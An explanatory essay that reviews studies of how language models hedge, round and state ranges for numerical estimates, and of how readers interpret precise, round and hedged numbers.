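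The table shows five of the models. The error columns give the typical gap between a word's average confidence and the model's confidence in a new sentence containing that word. The last two columns show how closely the word rankings agreed between question sets, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation.

| Model | Error, same question set | Error, different question set | Agreement in ranking | Agreement without unhedged sentences |
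|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.11 | 0.22 | 0.86 | 0.39 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.16 | 0.29 | 0.46 | 0.18 |
| Qwen3 1.7B | 0.12 | 0.21 | 0.77 | 0.78 |
| Qwen3 4B | 0.10 | 0.20 | 0.79 | 0.47 |
| Qwen3 32B | 0.11 | 0.13 | 0.88 | 0.27 |

A word's meaning stayed fairly consistent within one set of questions, but for most of these models the error roughly doubled on another set. The rankings look stable across subjects when sentences without a hedge are included, but without them, four of the five models show only a weak or moderate tendency to rank "probably" and "possibly" the same way from one subject to the next. These models therefore distinguish hedging from not hedging more reliably than one hedge from another.

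Newer models had smaller errors, down to 0.08 for Gemini 3.1 Pro on the same question set. That low error is less impressive than it seems, because the model's words all stood for nearly the same confidence. If every word means about 0.9, a reader can guess 0.9 for any sentence and be close, but learns hardly anything from the choice of word.

Repeated answers can also agree and be wrong. A model that always gives the same wrong date has high internal confidence by this measure, so stating the date without a hedge would count as faithful.

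### Hedges that nobody asked for

The researchers in both of these studies told the models to express uncertainty, which most users don't do. In *Wrong with Confidence*, Sadi, Tasin and colleagues (2026) looked at the hedges that five models with public weights used without being told to. They registered their hypotheses before scoring the models' answers to 142 factual questions.

The models hedged 24.7% of their wrong answers and 11.1% of their right ones. Hedged answers were wrong 64% of the time and unhedged ones 40% of the time, so a hedge is some evidence that an answer is wrong. But three quarters of the wrong answers had no hedge, and the AUROC was only 0.56, where 0.5 is chance.

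The study also made each question harder without changing the answer, by removing the name it depended on. For example, "Of which tribe of Red Indians was Geronimo a chief?" became "Of which tribe was this chief?" The models asked for clarification a third of the time. When they answered anyway, they were wrong 52% of the time, up from 39%. If hedges tracked uncertainty, many more of these wrong answers should have included one, but the share rose only from 22% to 27%, which could be chance.

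Two features of the design may have reduced the amount of hedging measured. The instructions told the models to answer "accurately and concisely", and a concise answer has little room for hedges. The raters also counted only expressions like "I think" and "might" as hedges, and put "likely" and "generally" in the same category as plain statements.

### "Probably 200,000" and "about 200,000"

Almost everything so far concerns hedges about how likely an answer is to be right. Linguists have long distinguished these from hedges on quantities, which work differently. *Internal, Verbalised, and Perceived Confidence in Multilingual LLMs* (2026) recounts that George Lakoff described in 1973 how some hedges make the content of a statement fuzzier, and that later work by Bruce Fraser stresses how hedges let speakers show how committed they are to its truth.

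"About 200,000 cups" is a claim about a range of values, which the speaker may be quite sure of, while "probably 200,000 cups" keeps the figure but expresses less commitment to it. If a model answers "I think it's 221,340", the wording expresses some doubt but the figure keeps all six digits, so the café owner can't tell whether to doubt the last digit or the first. Ellinger and Groh (2026) similarly point out in *Teaching Language Models to Adapt Answer Granularity to Their Confidence* that "probably" before a full date of birth doesn't show whether the day, month or year is uncertain.

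Studies of hedging tend to merge confidence in a figure with its margin of error. The test set in *Can Large Language Models Express Uncertainty Like Human?* (2025) includes the sentence "I would say Zerxus is 6 feet in height." Five people rated the confidence it expressed between 55 and 70 out of 100. These ratings, like any confidence rating for a single figure, give no margin of error.

Cerda-Mardini, Chandar and Madathil (2026) come closest to testing how models put margins of error into words, in *Consistent but Miscalibrated*. They gave nine models 100 sample predictions of a probability, such as the probability of a flood, and had them choose two descriptions from fixed lists. One described how likely the event was, from "exceptionally unlikely" to "virtually certain". The other described how uncertain the prediction was, from "completely uncertain" to "completely certain". The samples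 came from 100 distributions with different centres and widths.

The models usually chose the same words when given the same input again. But their choices often contradicted the order of the numbers, more so for uncertainty than for likelihood. For example, they sometimes called a wider spread more certain than a narrower one. The problem remained even when the models were given the centre of each distribution and a number that determines its width, so that they didn't have to work these out from the samples.

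However, the scoring on the uncertainty task was harsh. For predictions near 55%, the standard deviation ranged from 1.6 to about 7 percentage points. A sensible person might call all of these predictions fairly certain, but the score penalised leaving any of the seven descriptions unused. Some neighbouring distributions also differed in width by only about 5%, which is very hard to see in 100 samples. These features of the task may partly explain the finding that models describe spread worse than likelihood.

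### Whether models round more when they know less

None of these studies measures how often a model writes "about" before good estimates versus bad ones. The evidence on round numbers is slightly better.

People round partly because they expect others to take a round number as approximate. Models don't seem to interpret round numbers this way. In *Non-literal Understanding of Number Words by Language Models*, Tsvilodub, Gandhi and colleagues (2025) told models what someone said about a price and asked what the item really cost. A listener should take "$51" more exactly than "$50", but the models did not show this human pattern, and at least one showed a strong tendency in the opposite direction. *CogGym* (2026) repeated one question with newer models. When Fred says his laptop cost $51, people give only about 19% probability to exactly $51, while GPT-5.2 gave it about 80% and a Gemini model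 100%. Few laptops cost $51, so people may have suspected a joke or an understatement as well as rounding. Reading numbers is also a different skill from writing them, but these results make it harder to assume that a model rounds to signal doubt.

A model could still round more when it is unsure, without intending to signal its uncertainty. In *Semantic Content Determines Algorithmic Performance*, Ríos-García, Alampara and Jablonka (2026) had four models count the items in long lists of things like cities, chemicals or phone numbers. In early trials, more than half of each model's wrong counts were multiples of ten, and for some models nearly all were. If the true counts were evenly spread, only about one in ten would be a multiple of ten.

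The paper doesn't report how many of the right counts were round, so we can't judge how well a round count signals an error. Suppose a model counts 60% of lists correctly, and 10% of its right counts and 60% of its wrong ones are multiples of ten. Then a round count would be wrong 80% of the time and any other count 23% of the time. That would make roundness a far better warning than the hedges that Sadi and colleagues found. But the models had the list in front of them, so a wrong count was a failed attempt at an exact figure. A model that can't keep count of 600 chemicals may give a round number even if it wouldn't do so for a city's coffee consumption.

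The results for dates are less encouraging. Ellinger and Groh asked four models when and where famous people were born and died. Without special training, the models often gave a full date when only the year was correct. For the small model Ministral 3, 38% of date answers were correct as given, but 75% were correct after the researchers reduced them to the year. For Gemma 4 31B, the figures were 50% and 83%. Part of this gain comes from people whose exact dates nobody has recorded, because the scoring counted any day or month given for them as an error. Asking the models to be less specific when unsure raised Ministral's accuracy by only one percentage point and Gemma's by seven.

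In these answers, extra detail was a poor sign of extra knowledge. However, a model recalls a date of birth rather than estimating it, and a date can be partly right in a way that an estimate of coffee sales can't.

No published study appears to have tested directly whether rounding and hedging track uncertainty in models' numerical estimates. A test would require a few hundred quantities with known values, and ordinary questions that mention neither rounding nor confidence. Researchers could record the number of digits in each answer and whether it contained a word like "about", then compare both with the size of the error. They would have to account for true values that happen to be round.

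Models could even give rounder numbers when they are more certain. A model may give the population of a well-known city as "8 million" because it has seen that figure in thousands of texts. If it has seen no figure for how much coffee a smaller city buys, it may multiply three guesses and report all six digits of the result.

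## Ways to make a model present a number as approximate

A developer who doesn't want a chatbot to print "221,340" for a guess can give the model guidance, retrain it, or have a program reformat its answer. All three approaches require some measure of how wrong the answer might be, which is the hard part to get.

### Written guidance

Microsoft's HAX toolkit, a collection of design patterns for AI products, tells designers in pattern 2B to match the precision of the numbers on screen to the precision of the system. It advises teams to find out how finely people in their field usually state such figures, then ask their engineers how precise the system can be. Teams should show rounded numbers, ranges or phrases such as "a few minutes" if the system makes mistakes, and can use finer units if it performs well. Microsoft warns that too many digits inflate users' expectations, which can frustrate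 them or lead them to abandon the product, and that too few lead users to underestimate the system.

A fixed rounding rule works for a product that makes one kind of estimate. The developers of a delivery app can compare its past predictions with the actual arrival times and decide to round to multiples of five minutes. A chatbot may be within 1% of the truth on one question and wrong by a factor of three on the next, so no fixed number of digits suits all its answers. Its developer needs an estimate of the error for each answer.

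AI companies also publish general rules for how their models should behave. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) includes defaults that users or developers can override. Any rule on rounding should probably be one of those, since the café owner may have a good reason to want the unrounded figure. According to OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* (2026), an update in August 2026 added a section called "Be clear about capabilities and limits". Anthropic's equivalent document for its mainline models is *Claude's Constitution* (2026). An outside summary of the same title lists "calibrated" among the traits that make up honesty.

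A calibrated model wouldn't present a guess as a count. But the principle of calibration doesn't settle whether the model should round, give a range or say "about", and writing a principle down doesn't guarantee that models will follow it. *Introducing Model Spec Evals* (Guo and Wolfe, 2026) announced a set of OpenAI tests that measure how well models follow the Model Spec, but it came out five months before the company added the new section.

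### Asking in the prompt

A user can ask for a range, and it helps to name a confidence level. Qin and Andriushchenko found that models' ranges contain the truth more often when the request names one. Asking the model to round is riskier, since the instruction may change the underlying estimate as well as the number of digits shown. Asking for the main reason for doubt gives the user something to check, but the model can offer a plausible reason that has little to do with its likely error.

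Researchers have tested requests for hedging words more thoroughly. Liu, Yona and colleagues (2025), in *MetaFaith*, tried several on 16 models and ten sets of questions. For each claim in an answer, a judge model rated how certain the wording sounded, from 0 to 1. The researchers compared this rating with the model's internal confidence, which they measured much as Liu and Cohan did, by asking the same question 20 more times. The score for a claim is

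1 − |how certain it sounds − share of repeated answers that support it|.

If a claim sounds 70% certain and half of the repeated answers support it, the score is 0.8. The researchers grouped answers by level of agreement and averaged the scores across groups, so that answers the model always repeats would count no more than answers it gives once.

When they weren't asked to express uncertainty, the models rarely hedged, and most scored about 0.5 or less. A model that always sounds certain should score 0.5, because its score at each level of agreement equals that level, and the levels average 0.5. Asking the models to express uncertainty raised their scores a little. With the best wording for each set of questions, GPT-4o mini's average rose from 0.45 to 0.52 and Gemini 2.0 Flash's from 0.41 to 0.61. No wording was consistently better than the others.

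MetaFaith is a way of writing better instructions, in which a strong model is given a strategy and writes a system instruction, the text that a developer places before every conversation. The most successful strategy described the target model as very good at sensing its own confidence and added examples of hedging phrases. The table gives scores on one set of general-knowledge questions. Where it shows two scores, GPT-4o wrote the instructions for one and Claude 3.7 Sonnet for the other.

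| Model | Plain request for uncertainty | Example hedges only | Example hedges and self-awareness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 0.60 | 0.66, 0.67 | 0.73, 0.72 |
| GPT-4o mini | 0.57 | 0.69, 0.68 | 0.75, 0.75 |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 0.51 | 0.60, 0.60 | 0.63, 0.64 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.53 | 0.69, 0.68 | 0.72, 0.74 |

Between half and three quarters of the gain came from the example hedges. Accuracy hardly changed, and people preferred the MetaFaith answers to those from a plain request 83% of the time.

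The scores are less impressive than they look, however. A model that put "there is an even chance that" before every claim would always sound 50% certain. The levels of agreement are on average 0.25 away from 0.5, so this model would score 0.75. No model in the table scores higher, even though a reader couldn't learn from the repeated phrase which claims to doubt. The models probably did vary their hedges, since people might otherwise have liked the answers less, but the score can't show that they varied them in the right places.

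### Training a model to hedge when its answers disagree

*Teaching Language Models to Faithfully Express their Uncertainty* (Eikema, Ilia and colleagues, 2025) describes Faithful Uncertainty Tuning, a method that trains a model to hedge. The training requires a set of questions but not their correct answers.

The researchers sampled ten answers to each of 5,654 questions. For each answer, a small language model checked how many of the other nine did not contradict it, and the researchers used this share as the answer's confidence. They then chose a hedge from a fixed table based on studies of how people understand hedging words. Confidence between 0.55 and 0.70 became "likely", between 0.80 and 0.90 "very likely", and above 0.90 "certain". Another model worked the hedge into the answer. The researchers then fine-tuned the original model on these hedged answers so that it would produce similar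 ones in a single attempt. Preparing the data took 15 hours and each round of training about two and a half hours on one high-end chip.

Training raised the open model OLMo2 13B from 0.52 to 0.78 on the same kind of score as MetaFaith's. Asking the untrained model to express uncertainty raised it only to 0.58. The gain carried over to two other sets of questions, where the trained model scored 0.76 and 0.77. The share of answers containing the right name or fact fell by 0.4 to 3.3 percentage points.

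A score of 0.78 is only just above the 0.75 that a constant "even chance" would get. There is better evidence here that the hedges varied, because the trained model used all nine phrases in the table, from "impossible" to "certain". But the measure rewards staying near the middle. As one would expect, the highest score, 0.81, came from a version trained to give its confidence as a number, which never expressed more than 80% confidence.

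Some of the hedged answers are also odd. When nearly all the other answers contradict the one the model gives, the hedge from the table is "impossible". The trained model used that hedge in 34% of its answers to the main test questions. A user who asks who directed a film and is told that it is impossible that a certain person did may well wonder why the model mentioned that person. The accuracy check counts such an answer as right if the name is correct.

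The method would need changes to handle quantities. Ten answers to the café question might all be different numbers between 120,000 and 400,000. If the checking model treats different numbers as contradictions, every answer gets a confidence of zero, and the method produces "It is impossible that the city buys 221,340 cups". The city is very unlikely to buy exactly that many, but the sentence doesn't help the café owner. A developer would have to measure the spread of the ten numbers instead and train the model to state it as a range. Even then, the model can be confidently wrong, as Eikema and colleagues acknowledge of their own method.

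### Scoring rules as training rewards

Training on real outcomes can correct errors a model makes consistently. In *How Proper Scoring Rules Shape LLM Forecasting*, Turtel, Wilczewski and colleagues (2026) trained the open model gpt-oss-120b on 7,076 yes-or-no questions about news events whose outcomes they knew. The model made eight forecasts for each question, and a scoring rule set the reward for each one. Training then made the model more likely to repeat the reasoning behind forecasts that scored above average.

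For example, suppose the model forecasts the same event twice, giving it a 10% chance in one answer and 30% in the other, and the event does not happen. The Brier penalties are 0.01 and 0.09, so training reinforces the reasoning that led to 10%. When an event does happen, the higher forecast gets the smaller penalty. Over thousands of questions, the model should get the lowest total penalty by stating the true probability.

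That holds for all five rules compared, since all are strictly proper. They differ in how much a change in the forecast affects the score at different points on the scale. If an event happens, having forecast 5% instead of 1% reduces the Brier penalty by about 8% of its maximum. With the logarithmic rule, the reduction is about 23% of the largest penalty that the researchers' limits allowed. The Beta(8,8) rule gives most weight to forecasts near 50% and hardly distinguishes 1% from 5%, while Beta(2,8) gives more weight to low probabilities.

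The researchers tested each version on 965 more questions. The calibration gap in the table is the average difference between the stated probability and how often the events happened.

| Training reward | Brier score | Calibration gap, percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 0.186 | 11.0 |
| Logarithmic | 0.165 | 4.3 |
| Brier | 0.165 | 5.7 |
| Spherical | 0.168 | 5.4 |
| Beta(2,8) | 0.168 | 4.5 |
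| Beta(8,8) | 0.173 | 9.5 |

All five rewards improved the forecasts, and the choice of rule affected calibration more than the Brier score. But each row comes from one training run. Turtel and colleagues trained three models with the logarithmic reward, which had calibration gaps of 3.1 to 6.3 points, and three with the Brier reward, which had gaps of 5.9 to 7.3 points. The logarithmic rule may be better for calibration, but the ranges overlap.

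The trained models used low probabilities much more often than the original did. Only 28.5% of the test events happened, so the original model probably overestimated how likely events were, and the training corrected this. A model trained on events that happen more often might not shift in the same direction. The comparison also doesn't show whether training changed how finely the models round, since a model can move from 40% to 20% without rounding any differently.

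Taking the median of five forecasts from the original model, without further training, lowered its Brier score from 0.186 to 0.179, about a third of the gain from training with the best reward.

In principle, the same approach could teach a model to give ranges that reflect its uncertainty about a quantity. The interval score would be the reward, and official statistics could provide the true values.

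### From 221,340 to a sentence

For a quantity like the café owner's, a developer can also leave the model unchanged and use a program to carry out most of the steps below. Nobody seems to have tested the full sequence.

The program multiplies the model's guesses without rounding, which gives 221,340. It then prompts the model for a 90% range, which might be 150,000 to 330,000.

Next, the program uses the conformal method to correct the range, based on the model's record on questions with known answers. Suppose that, in this record, the ranges would have had to extend 1.55 times as far on a logarithmic scale to contain the true answer 90% of the time. The upper end was 1.49 times the estimate, and 1.49 to the power of 1.55 is about 1.86, so the upper end rises to roughly 410,000. The same correction lowers the lower end to 120,000. The new range happens to match the one calculated from the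 errors in the three guesses.

The width of the corrected range determines the rounding step. A 90% range spans about 3.3 standard errors if the errors are normally distributed, so this range of 290,000 cups gives a standard error of roughly 88,000. A reasonable rule is to use the largest step of the form 1, 2 or 5 followed by zeros that doesn't exceed the standard error. Here the step is 50,000, so 221,340 rounds to 200,000. Rounding this way increases the typical error by 1% to 2%.

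The uncorrected range would have given a standard error of 55,000 and therefore the same rounding step, so the correction here changes the range but not the rounding. If the corrected range had been only 215,000 to 228,000, the step would have been 2,000 and the rounded figure 222,000.

Finally, the program puts the numbers into a sentence, such as:

"Shops in the city sell about 200,000 cups a day, with a 90% chance that the true figure is between 120,000 and 410,000. The biggest unknown is how much of their coffee people in the city buy outside the home."

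The second part should come from the error calculation, not from asking the model what is uncertain. If the owner found a survey showing that 35% was bought outside the home, the 90% range would narrow to about 150,000 to 320,000.

The four possible outputs give the owner different information:

| Output | What the owner learns | What the owner still doesn't know |
|---|---|---|
| "221,340" | The model's best guess | That it is a guess, and how far off it may be |
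| "About 200,000" | That the figure is approximate | Whether it may be off by 10% or by half |
| "120,000 to 410,000" | How far off a guess could be | The best single figure, and how likely the range is to contain the truth |
| The range with the main source of doubt | The same, and what to find out first | The best single figure, and the probability, unless the sentence includes them |

A range alone can mislead readers about the best guess. An owner who takes the midpoint of 120,000 and 410,000 gets 265,000, which is 20% higher than the model's estimate. The sentence above therefore also gives a central figure.

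The full sentence is also long, so a chatbot should probably follow Lewis's advice and use it only when a lot is at stake.

### When to keep the digits

A program should round an estimate only for display, and pass the unrounded figure and both ends of the range to any further calculation. Suppose the owner expects 0.5% of the market at 4 dollars a cup. The unrounded estimate gives takings of 4,427 dollars a day, and the rounded one gives 4,000. The difference is small compared with the uncertainty, but rounding early introduces it without any benefit. The owner needs the range more than the extra digits, because it puts the takings anywhere from 2,400 to 8,200 dollars a day even if the market share and the price are exactly right.

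Comparisons are another exception. If the model applies the same guesses to a second city with 660,000 people, it gets 243,474 cups, exactly 10% more than for the first. Both figures may be far off, but if the guesses are wrong in the same way for both cities, the errors largely cancel in the comparison. Rounding to the nearest 50,000 gives 200,000 and 250,000, which makes the second market look 25% larger. Rounding to the nearest 100,000 makes the two look the same. An owner choosing between the cities would be better off seeing the unrounded figures, or being told that the second market is probably about 10% larger.

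### When another model reads the number

Developers sometimes use one model to check another's answers against a source, and an approximate number can make this harder. In *NumPert*, Aarnes and Setty (2025) gave models claims from fact-checking sites along with the evidence and asked whether each claim was true or false. They then altered the numbers in the claims. In one version they rounded a correct figure and added "about", so that "1,025 dollars" became "about 1000 dollars". In another they replaced the figure with a range that contained it. Both changes left the claim true. In a third version they made the claim false by multiplying the correct figure by 0.5, 0.6, 1.4 or 1.5 before rounding it and adding "about".

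The table shows how often models called each kind of claim true when they had only instructions and no worked examples.

| Model | True claims, original | True claims, with "about" | True claims, with a range | False claims, with "about" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 80% | 69% | 55% | 11% |
| GPT-4o mini | 85% | 81% | 80% | 32% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 87% | 72% | 70% | 12% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, without reasoning | 83% | 61% | 44% | 5% |
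| Gemini 2.5 Flash, with reasoning | 72% | 68% | 62% | 11% |
| GPT-5 | 76% | 75% | 73% | 6% |

Rounding made several models reject claims that they would otherwise have accepted, and ranges reduced accuracy more than "about" did. Larger models were affected too. GPT-4o lost 11 percentage points, while GPT-4o mini lost only four, but the smaller model did well on true claims partly because it accepted claims too readily, including a third of the false ones. GPT-5 hardly changed its verdicts on true claims and still rejected nearly all the false ones. Gemini lost much less accuracy when it reasoned before answering.

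Some of the rejections may have been reasonable. The rules rounded dates to the nearest decade, so 2014 could become "about 2010", and a careful checker might object to that. The figures are also not a strict before-and-after comparison, because the original column covers 260 true claims and the rounded column covers only 170 of them.

Examples in the prompt gave mixed results. Aarnes and Setty tested Gemini without reasoning on true claims that used "about". Showing it one true and one false claim with explanations raised the share it accepted from 61% to 76%. When they instead showed it claims with altered numbers, labelled false, it accepted 60%. A developer can avoid most of the problem by sending the checking model the unrounded figure and rounding after the check. If the checker has to work from the finished text, its instructions should specify how large a difference from the source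 is acceptable.

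## How readers interpret round, precise and hedged numbers

A café owner who reads "about 200,000 cups" on a screen has only that sentence to judge how uncertain the estimate is. Most experiments on how people read such sentences used figures from news stories, official reports or other people. They measured how readers interpreted a number, how well they remembered it or how much they trusted it, but hardly any checked whether readers ended up with the right amount of confidence.

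### Whether a bare round number sounds approximate

Nguyen, Hofman and Goldstein (2022), in *Round Numbers Can Sharpen Cognition*, retell the story of an expedition that measured Mount Everest at exactly 29,000 feet and reported 29,002, so that nobody would think the figure was rounded. The surveyors assumed that people take an unhedged round number as approximate. In some user studies, readers did take such numbers as approximations and other numbers as exact.

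Katzir and Ariel showed 420 people a sentence such as "There are 30 marbles in the red bowl", followed by the real number, and asked whether the speaker's description was reasonable. People accepted round numbers much more often than other numbers when the sentence was off by three (30 for 33, compared with 32 for 35) or by seven, but not when it was off by 14. People evidently know that speakers round. But when the researchers asked a different group what the speaker had meant, offering either "30 marbles" or "27–33 marbles", that group overwhelmingly took the unhedged round number as exact.

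So if a chatbot tells a café owner that the city buys 200,000 cups, and the owner later learns that the figure is 230,000, the owner may not say the chatbot was wrong. Until then, though, the owner may have believed the figure was exactly 200,000.

In *Natural language of uncertainty*, Ferson, O'Rawe and colleagues (2015) found that respondents read unhedged numbers even more literally. They varied the numbers and hedges in hundreds of trivia statements and asked online workers for the lowest and highest values that each phrase allowed. When the number had no hedge, 94% of the answers gave the same value for both.

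Katzir and Ariel point out that this figure mixes round numbers with others, but that can't explain much of it. Even if only a quarter of the numbers were round, and workers gave ranges only for those, they would still have read about three quarters of the round numbers as exact. A more serious problem is that workers saw the statements in pairs that differed only in the hedge. Someone who reads "25%" next to "roughly 25%" has good reason to take the unhedged figure as exact.

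People may interpret larger numbers more loosely than the ones Katzir and Ariel used, which ran from 20 to 90. *Rounding and magnitude* reports that the range of values people accept for a round number grows with its size. Katzir and Ariel also deliberately removed all context, whereas the café owner knows, or could work out, that nobody has counted the city's cups. These experiments measured how people interpret numbers, and the results apply to a chatbot only if its users assume that it rounds for the same reasons as a person.

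### What "about" adds

Writers hedge round numbers more often than other numbers. This is odd if readers already take round numbers as approximate, and in the user studies that found they do, adding a hedge to a round number didn't change how readers interpreted it. Adding a hedge to a number that wasn't round moved readers from an exact interpretation towards an approximate one. If Katzir and Ariel are right, the pattern is less puzzling, because a round number also needs a hedge to be read as approximate.

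Hedges can also make a number more informative by giving a direction, as "over 200,000" and "nearly 200,000" do. But readers disagree about what these words mean. In Ferson and colleagues' data, 42% of the lowest values that workers gave for "above" and "over" were higher than the number itself, so people differ on whether "above 6.3" includes 6.3. Some workers took "nearly" to mean just below the number, and others took it to mean either side of it.

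"About" worked better than no hedge, since almost nobody gave it a range of zero width. But 48% of the ranges for "about" were still narrower than rounding alone would imply. For example, a figure of 2,300 rounded to the nearest hundred could stand for anything from 2,250 to 2,350, and "about" should if anything widen that range. "Around", "approximately" and "roughly" produced much the same ranges as "about", so a developer can't use them to signal different amounts of uncertainty.

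Many readers would presumably take "about 200,000" to mean a range even narrower than 150,000 to 250,000, but the café program's corrected range was 120,000 to 410,000.

The workers' task was only about the hedge, so they had to think about it. Someone reading for information may miss it. In one experiment in *The effects of communicating uncertainty on public trust in facts and numbers* (van der Bles, van der Linden and colleagues, 2020), people in the UK read a short news article about migration. Those who read that "around 101,000" more people had arrived from the EU than had left rated the number no more uncertain than did those who read "101,000". In another experiment, "an estimated 116,000" had no effect either. These results suggest that many users won't notice a chatbot's "about", in which case it won't affect their confidence.

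### Remembering the number

Rounding has a benefit that doesn't depend on what readers infer. Nguyen and colleagues recruited 1,300 people online and analysed the answers of 1,047. Most of those excluded had failed a check on the instructions. Participants read three news items, each with two key figures. One group saw precise figures, for example that a university system had offered places to 28,752 of 41,282 transfer applicants. The other group saw rounded versions, in this case 30,000 and 40,000. Participants didn't know in advance that they would be asked about the numbers.

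The researchers then asked people to recall all six figures and counted an answer as right if it was within 10% of the precise figure, even for people who had seen only the rounded one. People who had read rounded figures got 68% right, compared with 49% for those who had read precise ones. They also made fewer large errors, such as remembering 40,108 as 4,000 or 400,000.

The gap was wider when participants had to calculate with the figures from memory, for example to work out what percentage of applicants had received offers. When the figures were rounded, 60% of the estimates were within 10% of the right answer, compared with only 27% when the figures were precise. This was partly because rounded figures made the arithmetic easier. Participants who had read rounded figures were 40 to 55 percentage points more likely to give an estimate consistent with the numbers they had recalled.

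But the researchers had adjusted the figures so that rounding to one digit never moved them by more than 10%. If real figures are spread evenly on a logarithmic scale, rounding to one digit moves about 35% of them by more than 10%, and someone who remembered one of those rounded figures perfectly would count as wrong. If the 68% success rate held for the other 65%, the overall rate would be about 44%, slightly worse than with precise figures.

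Rounding to two significant digits would avoid this problem because it never changes a figure by more than 5%. The experiment didn't test such rounding, but Nguyen and colleagues describe an earlier experiment in which people remembered five-digit accounting totals better when the last three digits were zeros.

This experiment measured memory, so it applies to a chatbot's answer only if the user works from memory instead of scrolling back or copying the figure. Precise recall also matters less when the figure is a guess. If the café estimate is typically off by 37%, an independent memory error of 10% raises the total error only to √(0.37² + 0.10²), or about 38%. Forgetting a zero would be much worse, and rounding seems to help prevent that. Neither group had to say how reliable they thought the figures were, so the experiment doesn't show whether someone who correctly remembers "200,000"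 doubts it more than someone who remembers "221,340".

### How many digits people want

Nguyen and colleagues also asked people how much rounding they would accept in a newspaper. For a celestial body with a diameter of 5,252,454 miles, the options ranged from keeping every digit to "about 5 million". In the first survey, which had usable responses from 72 participants, about 80% approved of keeping two or three leading digits (the digits before any trailing zeros), whatever the size of the number.

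In the second survey, with 215 usable participants, the options had no words such as "million", so "about 5.3 million" became "about 5,300,000". Participants now wanted more digits for larger numbers. On average, the minimum they would accept for a ten-digit number rose from about two leading digits to about four, or from rounding to the nearest hundred million to rounding to the nearest million.

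The researchers fitted a line to these answers:

fewest acceptable leading digits ≈ 1.29 + 0.26 × length of the number in digits.

For a six-digit number such as 221,340, this gives 2.85 significant digits, so the typical participant would want about 221,000. The café model's evidence supports one significant digit, or at most two, with the second only rough. A chatbot that rounds to the precision its evidence supports may look too vague to its users, though writing "million" should help with larger numbers.

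The problem may be worse when users never see the unrounded figure. Participants saw it before judging the rounded options, and Nguyen and colleagues suggest that people who hadn't seen it might accept less rounding because they wouldn't know how precisely the quantity had been measured. The surveys measured people's preferences, which could differ from what helps them remember or judge a number.

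### Digits as a sign of confidence

People seem to draw conclusions about a speaker from the number of digits in the speaker's estimates. Alexandra Jerez-Fernandez, Ashley Angulo and Daniel Oppenheimer tested this in two experiments published in 2014. In one, participants judged answers that other people had supposedly given to geography questions. Some answers were precise and others round. The Association for Psychological Science's *Precisely right. No doubt. Trust me* gives the example of 20.85 and 21 miles. Participants thought that people who gave more digits were more confident.

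In the other experiment, 163 people played a game in which they guessed the prices of products. According to InvestmentNews' *More precise numbers = more investment confidence*, the players saw suggestions such as "$60" or "$63" from audience members, then chose who would advise them in later rounds. They preferred those whose suggestions were more precise. Because the players were paid, their choices are better evidence of reliance than questionnaire ratings would be.

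The preference for precise numbers is partly justified when the advisers are human. Welsh, Navarro and Begg found that people's estimates tended to be more accurate when they had more significant figures, and that the number of figures contained information that people's stated confidence didn't. The pattern doesn't hold for everyone, since the less certain economists in Clements's study didn't round their forecasts more.

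A user who applies the rule to a language model is probably making a mistake, because the café model would have printed six digits even if its guesses were poor. But the result would apply to language models only if users treated the model as they treat a person who seems knowledgeable. Zhang and Schwarz (2013) report that fine-grained expressions stop influencing people's judgements once they doubt the speaker's expertise, trustworthiness or willingness to cooperate. *Cultivating credibility with probability words and numbers* adds that precision may not signal expertise if it seems unwarranted.

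*Context, precision, and social perception* compares describing a 49-minute journey as "forty-nine minutes", "fifty minutes" or "around fifty minutes". It finds that the choice affects how people see the speaker, but that the effect depends on the situation. A café owner might find "221,340" slightly absurd when asking for a rough idea, but reassuring when asking for a figure to put in a loan application.

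### Trust after a range or a statement of doubt

Organisations that publish statistics often worry that admitting uncertainty will reduce public trust in them. Van der Bles and colleagues tested this in four online experiments with 4,249 people and one on the BBC News website. In the first, participants read a figure such as the number of unemployed people in the UK (1,484,000). Some also saw a range, from 1,413,000 to 1,555,000. Others saw a sentence saying there was some uncertainty and the figure could be somewhat higher or lower. Everyone then rated how uncertain the number seemed and how much they trusted it.

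In *The effects of communicating uncertainty around statistics, on public trust*, Kerr, van der Bles and colleagues (2023) repeated the comparison early in the COVID-19 pandemic with 10,519 people in 12 countries. They used the share of infected people aged 70 to 80 who needed hospital care, which was about 17%, with a range of 10% to 34%. A further study with 2,309 people in the UK used average daily deaths, either for the past week or forecast for the coming one.

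The table shows how far ratings on a seven-point scale differed from those of people who saw the figure alone. An asterisk marks differences that could be due to chance. In the last row, the uncertainty ratings are for the forecast, and the trust ratings combine both weeks.

| Experiment | Range: perceived uncertainty | Range: trust in the number | Sentence: perceived uncertainty | Sentence: trust in the number |
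|---|---|---|---|---|
| Van der Bles and colleagues, first experiment | +0.64 | −0.21* | +1.68 | −1.01 |
| Kerr and colleagues, 12 countries | +0.17 | −0.15 | +0.38 | −0.26 |
| Kerr and colleagues, UK deaths | −0.05* | +0.11* | +0.45 | −0.36 |

Ranges reduced trust in the number slightly, and the vague sentence reduced it more. Trust in the people responsible for the number fell less. No range in the table reduced it significantly, and the vague sentence reduced it in only some experiments. But Kerr and colleagues cite an experiment in which people who saw a range for future COVID-19 deaths expressed less trust in scientists.

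Both teams conclude that communicators can safely give ranges. The results are less encouraging for user calibration, because ranges may preserve trust partly by going unnoticed. The forecast in the UK study was 591 deaths a day, with a range of 371 to 1,081. The top of that range is nearly three times the bottom, much like the café range, yet people who saw it rated the forecast no more uncertain than did people who saw only 591.

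The width of the range also made little difference in the experiments by van der Bles and colleagues. When they halved or doubled the range around the unemployment figure, so that it extended about 2% either side at its narrowest and about 10% at its widest, ratings of uncertainty didn't change significantly. They suggest that readers without further context couldn't tell whether a range was wide or narrow. A chatbot could supply some of that context, for example by adding that the true figure might be nearly double the estimate.

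The vague sentence probably reduced trust more because it raised more doubt. An additional analysis by van der Bles and colleagues suggests that statements of uncertainty reduced trust by making the number seem more uncertain. They acknowledge that this is a reasonable reaction. But the vague sentence doesn't show how much doubt is appropriate, so readers may have doubted a fairly solid unemployment figure too much.

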